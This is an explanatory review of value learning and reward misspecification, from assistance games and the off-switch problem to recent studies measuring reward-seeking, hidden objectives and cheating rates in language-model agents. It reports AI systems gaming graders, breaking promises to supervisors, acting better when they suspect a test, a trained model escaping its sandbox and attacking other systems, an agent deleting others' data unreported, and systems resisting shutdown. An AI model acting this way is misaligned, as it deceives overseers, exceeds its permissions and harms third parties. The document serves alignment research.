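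The method also depends on the designer having been right about the training environment. In CoastRunners, the lagoon was part of the course where OpenAI trained the boat. Maximising the score there produces circling, so the inference would count circling as a demonstration of what the designers wanted. It would work better if the system knew that its designers had pictured only boats racing, but then somebody would have to describe what they had pictured. Inverse reward design therefore helps in situations the designers never considered, but much less when the reward already fails in training. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left systematic mistakes by designers to future work.

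### Assistance games and the off switch

Alice's robot learns from a single message. In an assistance game, the person and the machine go on acting together, and the machine can learn from everything the person does. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the formal definition. There is a set of world states, a set of actions for each player, and a rule for how the world changes when they act. Both players receive the same reward,

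*R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; *θ*),

which depends on the state *s*, the person's action *a*ᴴ, the robot's action *a*ᴿ and a parameter *θ* that describes what the person wants. Only the person knows *θ*, though both players know how likely each value was at the start. Because the reward is shared, the person gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, and nobody has to add a separate reward for either.

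Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used this model in *The Off-Switch Game* to study whether a robot would let a person switch it off. An agent with a fixed goal has a reason not to allow this, since it usually cannot achieve the goal once it is off. In their game, the robot is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the person, announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the off switch, or switch itself off, which is worth 0.

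Suppose that the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.8 and −30 with probability 0.2. The robot does not know which, but the person does. Acting at once has an expected value of

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2.

If the robot waits, the person allows the action when it is worth +10 and presses the switch when it is worth −30. Waiting is therefore worth

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

The robot gains 6 by leaving the switch alone because its objective is to satisfy the person's preferences. If the person presses the switch, that is evidence that the action would have been harmful. More generally, the main theorem shows that when the person chooses rationally, waiting is never worse than the robot's other options, and it is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad.

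The calculation works because the person's choice depends on the value of the action. If the switch went off at random, waiting would be worth only some fraction of 2, and the robot would do better to act at once. It would also do better to act at once if the person could not judge the action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the child switch it off. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a version where people communicate their preferences imperfectly. If people are not fully rational, a system that is certain what they want will disable its switch.

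### When the prior excludes the truth

The designers of an assistance game specify which objectives are possible and how likely each one is, rather than the objective itself. Suppose they overlooked how the action could do harm, so the robot's prior excludes −30. The table shows what the robot then calculates.

| Robot's prior | Act at once | Wait for a person who is always right | Wait for a person who is wrong 1 percent of the time |
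|---|---|---|---|
| +10 or −30 | 2 | 8 | 7.86 |
| +10 only | 10 | 10 | 9.9 |

With the faulty prior, if the person never errs, the robot calculates an expected value of 10 whether it acts or waits, so it sees no gain from waiting. If the person might err even slightly, waiting looks worse, because by the robot's calculation the switch could only stop a good action by mistake. The true expected value of acting is still 2, and the robot bypasses the person exactly when the person has information the robot lacks.

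*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) builds a set of games around errors like this one. A system can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action worth 2 − 52*θ*, where *θ* is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the person knows which. The risky action is worth either 2 or −50. There is a 10 percent chance that the programmers have made a sign error, in which case the system calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52*θ*.

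A system with this error expects at least 2 from the risky action, whatever *θ* is, so it ignores an order to take the safe one. Learning *θ* would not help, because when *θ* is 1, the action is disastrous but the system calculates that it is worth 54. A sign error and *θ* = 1 occur together 5 percent of the time, which contributes −2.5 to the expected result. The other 95 percent of cases can contribute at most 1.9, so the person's expected result is negative, whatever orders they give.

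Adding an off switch changes nothing if the system can decide whether to obey, because it calculates that shutting down would forgo a large benefit. Carey then supposes that the programmers force the system to shut down when told to. The person can now order the safe action and, if the system takes the risky one anyway, shut it down before the harm occurs. This strategy yields 1 when the system works and 0 when it does not, or 0.9 on average.

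Even a forced shutdown fails if the system can keep people from pressing the switch. A large reward for shutting down would remove its reason to keep them away, but even a correctly programmed system would then shut down and achieve nothing. Programmers could instead set the reward for shutting down equal to what the system would have received by continuing, but its behaviour would then depend on trivial differences. It would leave the switch within reach if keeping people away slightly reduced its total reward, but would keep them away if the switch's parts were slightly useful for something else.

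Carey objects to the assumptions of the off-switch theorem, not to its proof. The theorem requires the robot's probabilities to be correct, but an off switch is most needed when the designers have made a mistake elsewhere. Carey argues that shutdown should depend on as little as possible, for example on one small module that programmers have checked thoroughly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had themselves warned that an agent too confident in its own evaluations would be hard to correct.

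How much doubt does a robot need? If the person is wrong 1 percent of the time and the robot gives −30 a probability of *q*, waiting is better when

0.99 × 30*q* > 0.01 × 10(1 − *q*),

which means when *q* is above about 0.0034. One chance in 300 is enough. A designer therefore does not need an accurate prior, only one that leaves some room for the truth. But a designer who has not thought of a possibility cannot easily give it a probability of one in 300. Carey points out that nobody can compute with every possible world and every possible set of values, so real systems will rely on approximations, and each of these may leave something out.

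### Behaviour does not determine preferences

A value learner also needs a model of how people's preferences lead to what they do. Suppose someone eats crisps every evening. They may like crisps more than they care about their health, or they may care more about their health but have little self-control. They may even hate crisps and always choose whatever they like least. All three explanations predict the same behaviour, so watching for more evenings can't show which is true. An assistant should buy more crisps if the first is true and perhaps hide them if the second is.

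In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that this problem is general, because any behaviour fits many combinations of preferences and ways of acting on them. They also showed that choosing the simplest explanation does not solve it. The absurd third explanation is hardly more complicated than the first, because it only reverses the person's preferences and the way they act on them, and the reversals cancel out.

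Designers of value learning systems have to assume something about how people behave, and the assumption may be wrong. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate found that in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from someone's behaviour, even a mild error in the model of behaviour can lead to a large error in the inferred reward.

For example, suppose a person gives benefits a week away only half the weight of immediate ones. Offered a treat worth 6 today or a health benefit worth 10 next week, they take the treat, because the delayed benefit counts as only 5. A system that assumes people are patient concludes that the treat is worth more than 10. If it can later provide either one immediately, it will choose the treat, although the person would prefer the health benefit. The system has inferred the wrong objective even though it observed the choice correctly.

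### Means mistaken for ends

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) analyses a mistake of this kind that common methods make. Suppose that Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the second case, a good assistant would look for healthier ice cream, but a system that assumes she chose what she enjoys will cook more vegetables.

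Reward models trained on comparisons are open to the same confusion. The usual formula assumes that people prefer one clip to another because of what happens in it. But people also prefer a clip because of what it will probably lead to, so the reward model gives high reward to steps on the way to a goal. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps and judge them by where they lead, the reward model learns only how promising each situation is, not how good it is in itself.

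An environment with three states shows how much harm this can do. An agent starts in an ordinary state with a reward of 0. From there it can move to a stepping stone, which has a reward of -1, and then to the goal, which has a large reward. After reaching the goal, it returns to the start. Suppose the agent takes 100 steps on average to get from the start to the stepping stone, and the goal's reward is 100. A full cycle then takes 102 steps and yields a total reward of 99, or about 0.97 per step.

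If the learned reward gives the stepping stone a value of 5 instead of −1, an agent that stays on it earns 5 per step by this measure, while one that completes the cycle earns about 1.03. Training therefore favours staying there forever, which yields a true reward of −1 per step, the worst result possible in this environment. Any value above about 0.99 for the stepping stone would have the same effect, so an error of 2 points is enough in a problem with a reward of 100.

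Similar behaviour has occurred in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to cross a ladder to fetch a key. An agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there, because the reward model had learned to assign that position a high reward. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist that treats compulsive handwashing by asking patients to resist washing, at first for a minute and then for longer. Cured patients leave, so a system rewarded for each short success could collect more reward by never moving on to the longer ones.

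Their result about what the reward model learns also holds for other environments, but they prove severe harm only for the three-state one. They expect trouble wherever the goal can be reached only rarely and it is easy to stay in a promising but worthless situation. In chess and many short tasks, it is not easy to stay in such a situation, so mistaking means for ends would do less damage.

### Preferences about things people do not see

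Soares identified two further difficulties for systems that learn from an operator. The first is that people have preferences about the world, but their behaviour depends on what they know about it. In his example, an operator asks a system to hide a friend who is in danger. The system could take the friend to safety, or it could abandon the friend and use the resources this saves to improve the operator's life. If it reports in both cases that the friend is safe, a trusting operator may prefer the second outcome. A system that learns from the operator's satisfaction will learn to abandon the friend, much as the robot hand learned to look as if it was grasping.

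A system might also change the operator's preferences. If it predicts that those preferences affect how it rates actions, it may rate highly any action that makes them easier to satisfy. Designers cannot forbid it to influence the operator, because every question it asks has some influence.

The other difficulty concerns the concepts in which people express their values. Soares imagines programmers who want a system to produce diamond. They label outcomes by the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, and write a tool that finds atoms in the system's model of the world. The system later develops a better physics in which the basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons. The tool no longer finds any atoms, so almost every outcome gets the same rating. The system's choices then depend on the tiny probability that its new physics is wrong and indivisible carbon atoms do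 exist.

A person would see that a nucleus with six protons is what the programmers meant by carbon. Soares wanted systems to make the same connection by going back to the labelled examples and working out what the labels referred to in the new model. He thought in 2015 that this would require new ideas. The same problem affects the system's model of its operator, which might first represent the operator as a simple set of preferences and later as a collection of cells. These problems can occur even when all the training data is correct.

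### Weaker assumptions and better questions

Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies when behaviour is interpreted with no assumptions, and weak assumptions may be enough to get useful results. In the off-switch example, if the person makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 8 − 14*e*. This is more than the 2 that the robot expects from acting immediately, as long as the person is right more than about 57 percent of the time. The robot can therefore conclude that it should wait without an accurate theory of human psychology.

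The more confident the robot is, the more often the person has to be right. If the robot gives +10 a probability of 0.95, the person has to be correct roughly 86 percent of the time. Weak assumptions are also more useful for deciding whether to defer than for deciding what to do. They can justify asking the person about the crisps, but they cannot establish which explanation is correct.

*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that people's values have a rational structure, so a system can infer some values from other values as well as from behaviour. Someone who values their health, for instance, probably values sleep. This would help a system extend what it has learned to new situations, provided the first values it inferred were right.

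Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, rely on questions instead. They argue that a reward function is a means to certain results, and that a designer with false beliefs about the environment may choose the wrong means. In their example, a supervisor has confused two switches, one that leads a robot to a safe state and one that leads it to an unsafe state. The supervisor would therefore think a reward for pressing the safe switch was wrong and a reward for pressing the unsafe one was right. They conclude that there may be no single "true" reward for a system to infer. Their proof depends on the reward being for pressing a switch, since a reward for reaching the safe state would work despite the supervisor's confusion. Still, people often reward the means, as most of Booth and colleagues' participants did.

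Mechergui and Sreedharan's method uses the designer's reward and a model of the designer's beliefs about the environment to infer what the designer expected the robot to do. The designer might want the robot to avoid places it would never visit under any of the best policies, and to reach places it would visit under all of them. The method then searches for a policy in the real environment that satisfies all these possible wishes. If none exists, it queries the designer about the places that prevent this, for example whether the robot really needs to avoid a particular cell.

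They tested the method on five kinds of grid, from 3 by 3 to 12 by 12 cells, in which the designer was wrong about details such as doors or obstacles. It needed 1.4 to 14 questions on average, far fewer than the number of cells, and took less than five minutes on the largest grids. Its policies never violated the designer's expectations. A simplified version of inverse reward design, which could not ask questions, violated about one to six expectations on average.

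The comparison favours the new method because the researchers left out the step in which the original inverse reward design calculates its uncertainty. More importantly, they gave the system the designer's exact beliefs and had a program with the correct answers respond to its questions. Mechergui and Sreedharan suggest learning the designer's beliefs from data, but a mistake there would make the system ask about the wrong places.

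A system can also stay uncertain about its model of the person. It could give some probability to impatience, weak self-control and error, rather than assume that everyone is patient, and update these probabilities as it learns. In the example of the treat, it would conclude that the person chose the treat either because it is worth more than 10 or because it was available sooner, and it could offer both options on the same day to find out. This reduces the harm from any one wrong assumption, but Carey's problem remains, because the true explanation still has to be among those the system considers.

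Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot in the off-switch game was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less able to pick a good action to propose, and this loss grew with the number of actions available.

### Assistance games since 2025

For most of their history, assistance games could be solved only in very small cases. The robot has to plan for everything it might come to believe about the person's goal, and the number of possibilities grows extremely fast.

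*AssistanceZero* (2025) applied the approach to a much larger problem. In its game, set in Minecraft, an assistant helps a person build a structure that only the person can see. There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible structures, whereas most earlier studies considered only a handful of possible rewards. The researchers paired assistants with a simulated person that had learned by imitation, and tested them on structures that had not appeared in training. Their assistant contributed 27 percent of the goal while the simulated person took 158 actions on average, and it did better than one trained with a carefully tuned standard algorithm.

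In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) still describe assistance games as largely intractable, but identify a class that can be solved exactly in one step. They also show how a robot can become impossible to correct even when its reward contains no error. In their example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes, and each has one block left to place. Shape A needs both blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

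Suppose that the person wants A, but the robot starts with a probability of only 0.2 for it. The person places a block at the side. Someone who wanted A would always do this, and someone who wanted B would do it half the time, so the robot raises the probability of A to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3.

The robot still considers B more likely, so it puts its own block on top, which completes B. If the person had placed the first block on top, the robot would have put the second at the side and also completed B. Whenever the robot's starting probability for A is below one third, the person cannot stop it from building the wrong shape.

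Lazarski and Fernández Fisac avoid this problem with a robot that assumes the person is trying to be understood. Someone who wanted B could have made that clear by placing a block on top, so a block at the side must mean A. The robot then builds A, however unlikely it considered A at first. The method takes about as much computation as planning with the goal already known.

This solution relies on a stronger assumption about the person. If someone who wants B places a block at the side without considering what the robot will infer from it, the robot will build A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac note that other researchers have criticised such methods as sensitive to wrong assumptions about people. They reply that the robot at least responds to what the person does, so a person who learns its convention can get either shape. Learning would not help a person working with the literal robot.

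Language models have since made it possible to describe goals in words. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) defines a conversational assistance game in which the unknown *θ* is a user's intent, written in ordinary language. The assistant uses a language model to predict how users with different intents would behave. In the benchmark, another language model plays the user. The researchers deliberately made it differ from the assistant's model of users, because an assistant will never have a perfect model of the people it serves. They also wrote a definite intent into the simulated user's prompt, whereas a real user may begin the conversation without one.

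## Finding and repairing a wrong objective after training

Developers would have to build value learning into a system from the start. Most current language models have instead learned from graders, so their developers have to work out after training what objective a model learned and correct it if it is wrong.

Test scores alone will not settle whether a model has the intended objective. A model that does what its developers intend and one that does whatever it predicts its grader will reward behave alike wherever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, which is nearly everywhere if the grader is good. The CoinRun agent's goal became apparent only when researchers moved the coin away from the wall. The equivalent test for a language model is a situation in which the grader rewards something other than what the developers want.

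### Setting the grader against the developer

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking. A model that hacks its reward by always marking difficult tests to be skipped may have learned only that trick. A reward-seeking model may behave well for as long as good behaviour scores well.

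The simplest test for reward-seeking would be to state the grader's preference in the prompt and see whether the model follows it, but a capable model may disbelieve the statement or recognise the test. In one transcript, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. A reward-seeking model that sees through the test therefore gives the same answer as a well-intentioned one.

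Højmark and colleagues instead changed the model's beliefs by training it to predict the text of about 4,600 documents. A language model wrote the documents, which included news articles, memos and academic papers, and set them in a world where a particular claim was true. They described what the grader rewards but left out how AI models behave, because the model being trained might simply have copied that behaviour.

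Giving a model one new belief is not enough to show whom it is trying to please. Python programmers can build a list with a loop or with a shorter form called a comprehension. If a model learns that its grader rewards comprehensions and starts to write more of them, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have concluded that users like comprehensions too. The researchers saw this kind of inference in early trials. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned of an invented European law requiring comprehensions, decided that the leadership must support the law, and complied.

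They therefore trained two copies of each model on opposite claims. In one copy's documents, the grader *G* prefers a feature *f* and another party *D*, such as the users, prefers its opposite. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are the other way round. The grader gap is

*R*(*G* prefers *f*, *D* prefers not-*f*) − *R*(*G* prefers not-*f*, *D* prefers *f*),

where *R* is how often the model's code shows the feature. If the first copy used comprehensions 90 percent of the time and the second 30 percent, the gap would be 60 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the users would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both parties would have a gap of about zero.

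To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, it wrongly found that the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this failure to that version's training, since the original model already leaned towards the grader.

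A second check used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on programming tests. This training raised the average grader gap for comprehensions from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. Redwood's staff had independently judged that gpt-oss-120b had adopted cheating more strongly. The documents did not mention the exploits these models had learned, so the larger gap suggests a broader sensitivity to graders' preferences.

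### How o3 changed during training

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints, saved copies of a model from different stages of training. All four came from a single reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that was meant to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. Each checkpoint required 36 separately trained copies, one for every combination of three coding-style features, six pairs of parties and two directions.

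The gap in favour of the grader, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew from the early to the late checkpoints, whether the opposing party was the users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. Gaps between pairs that did not include the grader changed comparatively little. If later checkpoints had simply responded more strongly to any new document, every gap would have widened. The trend was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

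Coding style is harmless, so the researchers ran the same test on honesty. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other copy learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for its task. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise, in about 300 attempts in each case.

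| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The belief that the grader rewards finishing multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 for the early checkpoint and by about 68 for the late one. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed the same pattern.

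The late checkpoint broke its promise at a rate of 87 percent, close to its rate before it had read any of the documents, so the documents had not made an honest model dishonest. The model largely stopped breaking its promise when it learned that the grader valued honesty, and developers who saw only that 9 percent rate would have thought it honest.

Some of the model's written reasoning supports this interpretation. In one attempt, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, reasoned that the grader would run unit tests, and decided to make the promise and break it. The researchers chose that transcript because it was striking, so it does not show how common such reasoning is.

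The main weakness is that all the evidence of a trend comes from one training run of one model. The tasks were mostly short, and the figures do not describe the released o3, which also had safety training. Højmark and colleagues examined whether later checkpoints had absorbed the documents better or had more room to recall them in longer reasoning, and concluded that neither accounted for the rise. They had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably, so a result of zero on a new model could mean either that it does not seek reward or that it did not absorb the documents.

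The measure also does not show why a model follows its grader. The model might value approval for its own sake, or seek approval to protect some other goal from retraining. These motives look the same while a grader is present.

### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Adding variety to training is the usual repair for goal misgeneralisation, and it worked for the CoinRun agent. It may not work against reward-seeking, since a model that correctly predicts what each new grader rewards will score well in every new environment.

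More varied training might even make reward-seeking more likely. The mathematical framework in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., December 2026) predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, such training favours strategies that work across environments, and seeking reward is one of these.

Suppose developers can run 10,000 training attempts. If they use them all on one task, the model can practise a skill specific to that task 10,000 times. If they divide them evenly among 100 tasks, the model can practise each task-specific skill only 100 times, but it could still practise a strategy that works on every task, such as working out what the grader checks, up to 10,000 times.

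*Physics of RL*, an earlier essay, gives a simplified account of the process. It divides attempts into those in which the model reasons about reward and those in which it does not. Training makes the more successful kind more common, and each kind improves with practice. Reasoning about reward is rare at first but has an advantage. With only one environment, attempts without such reasoning get nearly all the practice and may become equally successful before reward-seeking has spread. Both kinds can eventually reach a perfect score, after which training favours neither.

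When a model is trained in many environments, a small increase in reward-seeking in one also raises it in the others, and these increases add up. In the essay's simulations, reward-seeking could become dominant from a very low starting probability if there were enough environments. The number of environments required followed a power law: each tenfold reduction in the starting probability multiplied that number by roughly the same factor.

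The result depends on two assumptions. Reasoning about reward must give an advantage on average, and it must carry over to new environments at least as well as ordinary skills do. The second assumption is debatable, because variety should favour any general ability, including those that developers want. A reader of the essay gave the example of arithmetic, which also carries over well and is not reward-seeking. The first assumption depends partly on the grader. When a grader accepts wrong answers, a model gains more by studying it, so errors in the specified objective could help make reward-seeking worthwhile. The o3 results fit the theory but do not test it, because Højmark and colleagues did not vary the number of environments.

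### Auditing a planted objective

Højmark and colleagues knew which conflict to look for, but an auditor who is given only a model has to discover what might be wrong with it. In 2025 Anthropic researchers tested whether people could do this (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*).

Researchers first trained a model on documents about 52 invented flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these flaws and to conceal this. The model also exploited the remaining flaws, which it had only read about, suggesting that it had learned a general objective of pleasing reward models.

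Four teams who did not know the objective had three days to investigate. Three of them could examine the model's parameters and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and it failed. The successful teams used several methods:

- They searched the training data for suspicious material.
- They tried prompts designed to make the model reveal what it knew about reward models.
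- They used sparse autoencoders, a technique that breaks a model's internal activity into patterns that people can often interpret.

The exercise shows that auditors can find a concealed objective, but the conditions were favourable. The training data contained documents that spelled out the flaws, whereas an accidental error leaves no such description. For example, nobody at OpenAI had written that the Nerdy reward favoured goblins. The teams also had good reason to suspect there was something to find. Three successes and one failure, from four teams auditing a single model, are only weak evidence about how much access matters.

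Internal activity can also show what a model's written reasoning leaves out. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found signs of grader awareness inside Claude Opus 4.8 in about 5 percent of the training episodes it sampled, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. In Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reduced the activity that represented the grader, which changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. This is stronger evidence than the signs alone because it shows that the representation affected the model's behaviour. However, a model can be aware of a grader without preferring the grader's wishes to the developer's.

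### Current rates of reward hacking

Most outsiders can only measure behaviour. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios come from 11 environments and that each variant runs five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

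| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The difference between the two ends of the table is far too large to be chance. Differences near the top are less certain, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. An average also doesn't show where the cheating happens. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4 percent, about the same as a model that cheated occasionally in all of them. The first model could be much more dangerous to anyone whose work resembles that scenario.

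Low rates are evidence that current training need not produce reward hacking, but they also depend on the test. In June 2026, METR detected a higher cheating rate in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with its standard set-up. Five months later, two newer OpenAI models had the lowest rates in Gray Swan's test. OpenAI may have made great progress, or the two tests may provoke different kinds of cheating.

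Some cheating also escapes detection. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses a language model to look for cheating in records of agents' reasoning and actions, and treats the results as lower bounds because the model may miss some cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids relying on a judge by building exploits into its tasks whose use a program can detect. The count is reliable for these planted exploits, but an agent might find others.

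Instructions also affect how often models cheat. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts and audited each of the 1,518 attempts. With no warning, 37.1 percent of the passes involved cheating, such as finding a published solution online. The models passed 41.5 percent of the tasks but solved only 26.1 percent without cheating. The strictest prompt, which listed the forbidden methods and threatened automatic failure, reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, a much larger effect than METR's brief requests had in 2025. However, four models cheated more when warned, and cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test's infrastructure.

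### Two readings of a low score

A model with a low score may have learned not to cheat, or it may have learned to avoid cheating only when it expects someone to check. The strict prompt in Kouremetis's study could have worked either way, since it told the models both what the task required and what would happen if they were caught.

In a tentative finding from November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of attempts in one environment, but in only 7 percent when the prompt included a statement that this was a test. Suppose these rates held more widely, and the model recognized an evaluation as a test in 90 percent of runs without being told. The cheating rate in the evaluation would then be 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 34, or 9.7 percent, while the rate in real use would be 34 percent.

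That calculation goes well beyond the evidence, which covers one model in one environment. Announcing a test may also have served as a reminder to follow the rules. Even so, anyone relying on the model needs to know how it behaves without the reminder.

OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being evaluated has influenced the results of tests for misaligned behaviour. Anthropic decided not to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on three extreme scenarios, including blackmail (quoted in Willison, 2025). The model had often written that it seemed to be in a test, so Anthropic did not trust its good behaviour to show what it would do in a real case.

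Anthropic has since built a model whose good scores are known to be misleading. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 production environments that they knew it could exploit. The resulting model, Hacker-Opus, learned to cheat in training and went further in simulations, where it broke out of its isolated environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. One simulation was based on a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The version of Claude from before this training never made an unauthorised attack.

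Yet Hacker-Opus appeared aligned when it had no clear grader to satisfy or could not gain reward by misbehaving, and the researchers found its misalignment very hard to detect with ordinary behavioural tests. They also found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek reward beyond the current task. It therefore behaved more like a model that would do almost anything to pass its current test than like one protecting a long-term plan.

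Hacker-Opus behaved worse when it saw a grader it could satisfy by cheating, while Fable 5.2 behaved better when it learned of a test. A model that acts on what it expects an evaluator to reward could show either pattern, because evaluators reward different things. Hiding every sign of a test might therefore expose misbehaviour in a model like Fable 5.2 but conceal it in one like Hacker-Opus. Comparing the same model under opposite beliefs, as Højmark and colleagues did, covers both cases, but only for the beliefs that researchers think to vary.

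### Correcting the reward and retraining

The direct repair is to correct the specified objective and retrain. This worked for the health tool's label and for OpenAI's goblins, but only after someone identified the error.

Reward-seeking is harder to train away than a general habit of exploiting tests. Suppose developers fix the grader for programming tasks but overlook a similar flaw in the one for spreadsheets. A model with the habit should exploit both graders less, because it uses the same parameters for both tasks. A reward-seeking model could learn that programming graders now check more carefully, and go on cheating with spreadsheets. Both models' programming scores would look equally good. Højmark and colleagues cite some early evidence for this concern from their groups' previous work, in which training against deceptive behaviour carried over to new situations less well when the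 model was more aware of its graders.

Developers could also use the grader gap as an alarm during training. A sudden rise in the gap might show that the grader has begun to reward something the model classifies as unwanted, and developers could then look for the fault in the grader. If they trained the model to reduce the gap, the measure would become part of the objective, and they would face the problem that Pan and colleagues described for their detectors.

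### Inoculation prompting

Developers rarely find every exploit, so another approach is to limit what a model learns from the ones that remain. In inoculation prompting, developers tell the model in the training prompt that it may use the exploit. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues tested this at Anthropic in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025).

Researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it in real programming environments where it could use them. Once it had learned to cheat, it also behaved worse in unrelated tests, for example by sabotaging code and cooperating with malicious users. Changing one line of the training prompt to present cheating as acceptable reduced this wider misbehaviour by 75 to 90 percent, although the model still cheated in more than 99 percent of its training attempts.

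A plausible explanation is that training strengthens both the rewarded action and the reasoning behind it. A model that is rewarded for editing a test file against its developers' wishes is also rewarded for disregarding those wishes. If the prompt permits the edit, the model can make it while still obeying the developers, so rewarding it is less likely to strengthen disobedience.

Inoculation prompting does not correct the specified objective or teach the model to do the task properly. A programmer who uses the model still needs working code, whatever the training prompt allowed. The method also assumes that the model will not extend the training prompt's permission to other situations.

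Inoculation prompting may not fully remove the wider misbehaviour. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues found that common interventions can hide misalignment behind contextual triggers, so that a model seems repaired in ordinary tests but misbehaves in particular contexts. Højmark and colleagues cite this work as a reason to regard inoculation prompting as only a partial remedy. A developer who checks the repaired model with standard prompts could miss the remaining fault, just as the original training did, because none of those prompts contains the situation in which it appears.

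Qi and colleagues recommend combining inoculation prompting with efforts to keep exploits out of training. Developers would attack their own environments to find flaws before a model does, and monitor training records for cheating. Each flaw they fix removes an error from the specified objective, so the training prompt only has to limit the effects of the flaws they miss. But Qi and colleagues expect such flaws to become harder to eliminate as models grow more capable.
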